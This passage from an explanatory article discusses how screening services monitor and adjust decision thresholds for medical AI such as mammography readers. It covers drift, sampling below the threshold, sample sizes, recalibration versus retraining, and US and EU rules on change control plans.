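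Random variation can also raise a threshold. Suppose that in the long run an AI recalls 1.5 points more women than the readers, which is within the London limit. In a review of 1,000 women, chance alone would push the measured gap above 2 points roughly three times in ten. If the service raises the threshold each time, and never lowers it after a fortnight when the gap is small, the threshold will end up too high even though neither the AI nor the patients have changed.

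*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* gives an idea of how many cancers could be missed by recalling fewer women. Dutch radiologists recall only 2.26% of the women they screen. The study estimates that recalling 1 percentage point fewer would miss 0.65 cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 15 women not recalled. Recalling up to 1 point more would find at most 0.29 extra cancers per 1,000, or one for every 34 extra recalls. The London AI was recalling far more women than the Dutch radiologists, so the first reductions in its recalls probably missed fewer cancers per recall avoided, but that number rises as a service keeps reducing recalls.

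Recall rates are a poor guide to the quality of an AI. Ciurescu and colleagues found that recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. They concluded that the change depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

### Finding the cancers below the threshold

As long as a person still reads every mammogram, the quickest check is to calculate the share of cancers found by that person that the AI also flagged. If the share drops from 55 out of 60 to 48 out of 60 after a change of threshold, the new threshold is probably too high. Biopsy results are usually available within weeks, so the service does not have to wait three years.

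The reader must judge the images without seeing the AI's result, or the two will agree too often. But at four of the five NHS services in the study, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

A human reader also misses cancers that an AI can find. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women in Aberdeen, and that using AI led to the detection of 11 more. When Kelly and colleagues simulated the AI as second reader, the AI and the first reader together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two human readers had found. Comparing the AI with a human reader can therefore show that its sensitivity is falling, but can't show the total number of missed cancers.

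If the AI clears some mammograms on its own, nobody reads them and this check disappears. The service then has to re-examine a sample of the people below the threshold, but a purely random sample is inefficient. At the rate in the London study, about 79 of 10,000 women would have a cancer that screening could find. An AI that caught 91% of those cancers would miss 7. If it flagged 650 women in all, the 7 would be among the 9,350 it did not flag, and a radiologist who read the mammograms of 1,000 of those women would probably find one missed cancer or none.

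A better plan is to sample more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose that 5 of the 7 missed cancers are among the 500 unflagged women with the highest scores. The radiologist could re-read the images of all 500, plus a random tenth of the other 8,850, and count each cancer found in that tenth as ten. Kelly and colleagues cite an average of 25 seconds per reading, so these 1,385 readings would take less than ten hours.

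The same idea works with other tests. In Manila, the programme could have offered a sputum test to a random sample of people with low scores. Sampling is harder to justify when the definitive test is a biopsy.

Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist overlook will appear only in later records. A service can find them by linking its screening results to a cancer registry and counting interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. This requires good records, but Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers. They added known cases to raise each service's interval cancer rate to the rate in a national system.

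The service should also store every score, including those below the threshold. It can then calculate what results a different threshold would have given, as the London researchers did when they compared the new thresholds with the original ones week by week.

### How many screens does it take?

A rise in recall from 6.5% to 11% would be clear after about 230 women, which is two or three days' work for a service that screens 25,000 women a year. A fall in sensitivity takes far longer to detect, because only women with cancer provide information about it.

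The table shows how many cancers a service would need to detect a fall in the AI's sensitivity from 91%, with an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of screens is based on the London study's cancer rate of 0.79%.

| Sensitivity falls from 91% to | Cancers needed | Women screened | Time at 25,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71% | about 22 | 2,800 | 6 weeks |
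| 81% | about 70 | 8,900 | 4 months |
| 86% | about 240 | 30,400 | 15 months |

A large fall in sensitivity therefore shows up fairly soon, but a moderate one could last more than a year before anyone could be confident of it. During those 15 months, an AI with a sensitivity of 86% would miss about 12 more of the 240 cancers than it would at 91%.

These figures cover only cancers that screening finds. Interval cancers are rarer, at about 3 per 1,000 women. To detect a rise from 3.0 to 3.6 per 1,000, with the same chances of error, a service would have to screen about 55,000 women and follow each of them for three years. One service can't do this quickly, so it makes sense to pool results nationally.

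Kelly and colleagues give their own estimate for checking a subgroup, such as women of one ethnicity. To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, they say, researchers would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of cancers is reasonable. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

where *s* is the sensitivity and *n* the number of cancers. It comes to 5 points with 150 cancers if the sensitivity is 89%, and with 200 if it is 85%.

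The published estimate of the number of examinations needed looks too low. At a cancer rate of 0.79%, finding 150 cancers takes about 19,000 examinations and finding 200 takes about 25,000. The estimate implies a rate of 1.3% to 1.5%, which is closer to the study's rate of 1.7% for all cancers within 39 months. But the AI's sensitivity for those cancers was only 54%, and measuring that to within 5 percentage points would take about 380 cancers, or 22,000 examinations. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the women at a service with 25,000 screenings a year, reaching any of these totals for that subgroup would take eight to ten years.

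The live study was much smaller. At its average cancer rate, the 5,588 women screened after the thresholds changed would have had about 44 cancers, which gives a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The researchers had not designed it to measure accuracy, and it could not show whether the new thresholds led to more missed cancers. To check whether an AI remains fair to different groups, they suggest using longer, overlapping periods and several measures at once.

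### Move the threshold, recalibrate or retrain?

The right remedy depends on what has changed. If a miss or a false alarm has become more or less harmful, the service should change the threshold, not the model. Data on the model's accuracy cannot show that these harms have changed. Suppose a clinic uses a 5% threshold because a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and then replaces the follow-up biopsy with a scan that does half as much harm. A miss is now 38 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold should fall to about 2.6%.

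If the model's probabilities are wrong but it still ranks patients well, the service can recalibrate the probabilities. For a single decision, moving the threshold can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a clinic with a higher prevalence, a threshold of 1% on the original scores was equivalent to 5% on the corrected ones.

Recalibration is better than changing the threshold when doctors see the probability or use it for more than one decision. Suppose a clinic orders a scan at 5% and a biopsy at 30%. Without recalibration, the clinic would have to change those thresholds to about 1% and 7%, and a doctor who saw a score of 8% would have to remember that the actual risk was above 30%.

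If the model has become worse at ranking patients, neither remedy is enough. Ali and colleagues' digital mammography model, which failed on film images, would need retraining on them, and clinicians should not use it for film until then. Retraining also changes what the scores mean, so someone has to choose the threshold again.

The London AI still ranked patients well, so moving its threshold was a sensible response. Kelly and colleagues expect this to work for moderate changes but think a substantial change in how machines take images may require retraining. They also found that the scores were not calibrated well enough to be used as probabilities, and suggest that a calibration step might make it easier to set thresholds consistently across sites.

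Recalibration requires outcomes for patients on both sides of the threshold. If a hospital tests only the patients the system flags, it can check the predicted probabilities above the threshold but not those below it, where all the missed cases are.

Some researchers want the correction to happen automatically. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that estimates cardiac patients' risk of deteriorating in intensive care. It recalibrates itself for a hospital when its predictions drift from the outcomes there. This is more practical in intensive care than in cancer screening, because staff soon know whether a patient has deteriorated. Boulanger has tested the system only on past records.

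Automatic recalibration can be dangerous because a useful alert changes the outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and 30 of them would deteriorate without help. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases. Only 15 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the model is recalibrated to 15% and the alert threshold is 20%, the next 100 such patients get no alert, and 30 of them deteriorate. To avoid this, a hospital has to record what staff did after each alert and account for it when recalibrating.

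Boulanger also shows how a model can come to depend on hospital routine. Twenty-nine of the system's inputs recorded how staff had documented and managed a patient rather than any measurement of the patient's body. These inputs alone gave an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.816 for the whole system. Removing them lowered the AUC by only 0.007, but as long as the model uses them, a new form or a change in how often nurses record observations could change patients' scores.

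### When to review a threshold

Kelly and colleagues regard the best interval between updates as an open question. A fixed date, such as once a year, is a useful minimum, but some events should lead to a review straight away:

- The hospital installs a new scanner or new software on an old one. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most studies have tested an AI at one site with one manufacturer's machine, so published results may not cover the new one.
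- The manufacturer updates the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that commercial mammography programs receive regular updates. A hospital can run the old and new versions on stored images from patients whose diagnoses it knows, and compare the misses before it switches.
- The share of people flagged moves outside its expected range in either direction. A sudden fall deserves as much attention as a rise.
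- The AI flags a smaller share of the cancers that human readers find, or interval cancers become more common.
- The patients change, for example because the service invites a new age group or begins to receive referrals from another hospital.
- The follow-up test, the treatment or the waiting time changes, because each affects the harm of an error.
- The hospital changes how it defines or records the disease.

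A review can end without changing the threshold. The reviewer should first check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce and whether it affects everyone or only one machine or group. Anyone proposing a change to reduce false alarms should estimate how many more cancers it will miss. If the service can't estimate that, it could keep the old threshold for a while and have human readers handle the extra cases, or make a smaller change and check more of the people just below the new threshold.

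### Who may change it

Some products, such as the tuberculosis software in Manila and Epic's sepsis alert, let the user set the threshold. In others, only the manufacturer can change it, and the manufacturer may need permission to do so.

In the United States, a software change that significantly affects how well a medical device performs can require a new application to the FDA. Manufacturers can avoid repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces these plans to a law that lets a manufacturer make the listed changes without a new application if the device remains safe and effective.

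The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) describes a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assesses their risks. The plan can include changes for a single hospital if it states which local conditions would justify them. The manufacturer must not introduce a change that fails its planned test. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the guidance for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

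None of the guidance's worked examples involves changing only a threshold. In the closest one, a manufacturer wants to retrain an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms. It may do so without a new application only if sensitivity stays within a margin set beforehand in the plan. The London rule had no such lower limit on sensitivity, and adding one would correct its main weakness.

The guidance also has manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each version were compared only with the one before and allowed to lose up to 3 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lower sensitivity from 91% to 76%.

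US rules are still developing. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, a draft since January 2025, was on its list of documents to finish in the 2027 fiscal year. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

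In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most AI medical devices and assess later changes to them. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a clearer system for handling such changes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that notified bodies would have to distinguish changes that need no advance notice, those that need no advance approval and those that need approval first. They could also agree on a change control plan with the manufacturer, which could then make the agreed changes without fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

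The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a committee of the European Parliament has kept most of it and added some changes. Baker McKenzie expects a further delay even after the law passes, because notified bodies would have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

AI medical devices also fall under the EU's AI Act. The Commission had wanted to exempt them from much of it, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully covered. Most will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

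EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, while Great Britain has its own rules. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* confirms that the proposed reform of that EU law would apply in Northern Ireland too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for change control plans. National approaches may therefore become more alike.

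In breast screening, national guidelines are part of the problem, along with device law. The NHS programme requires two human readers, so the AI that Kelly and colleagues tested could not replace one of them unless the guidelines changed. If the programme makes that change, it could require each service to measure how many of the cancers found by human readers the AI also flags, and to report the figure whenever anyone moves the threshold.
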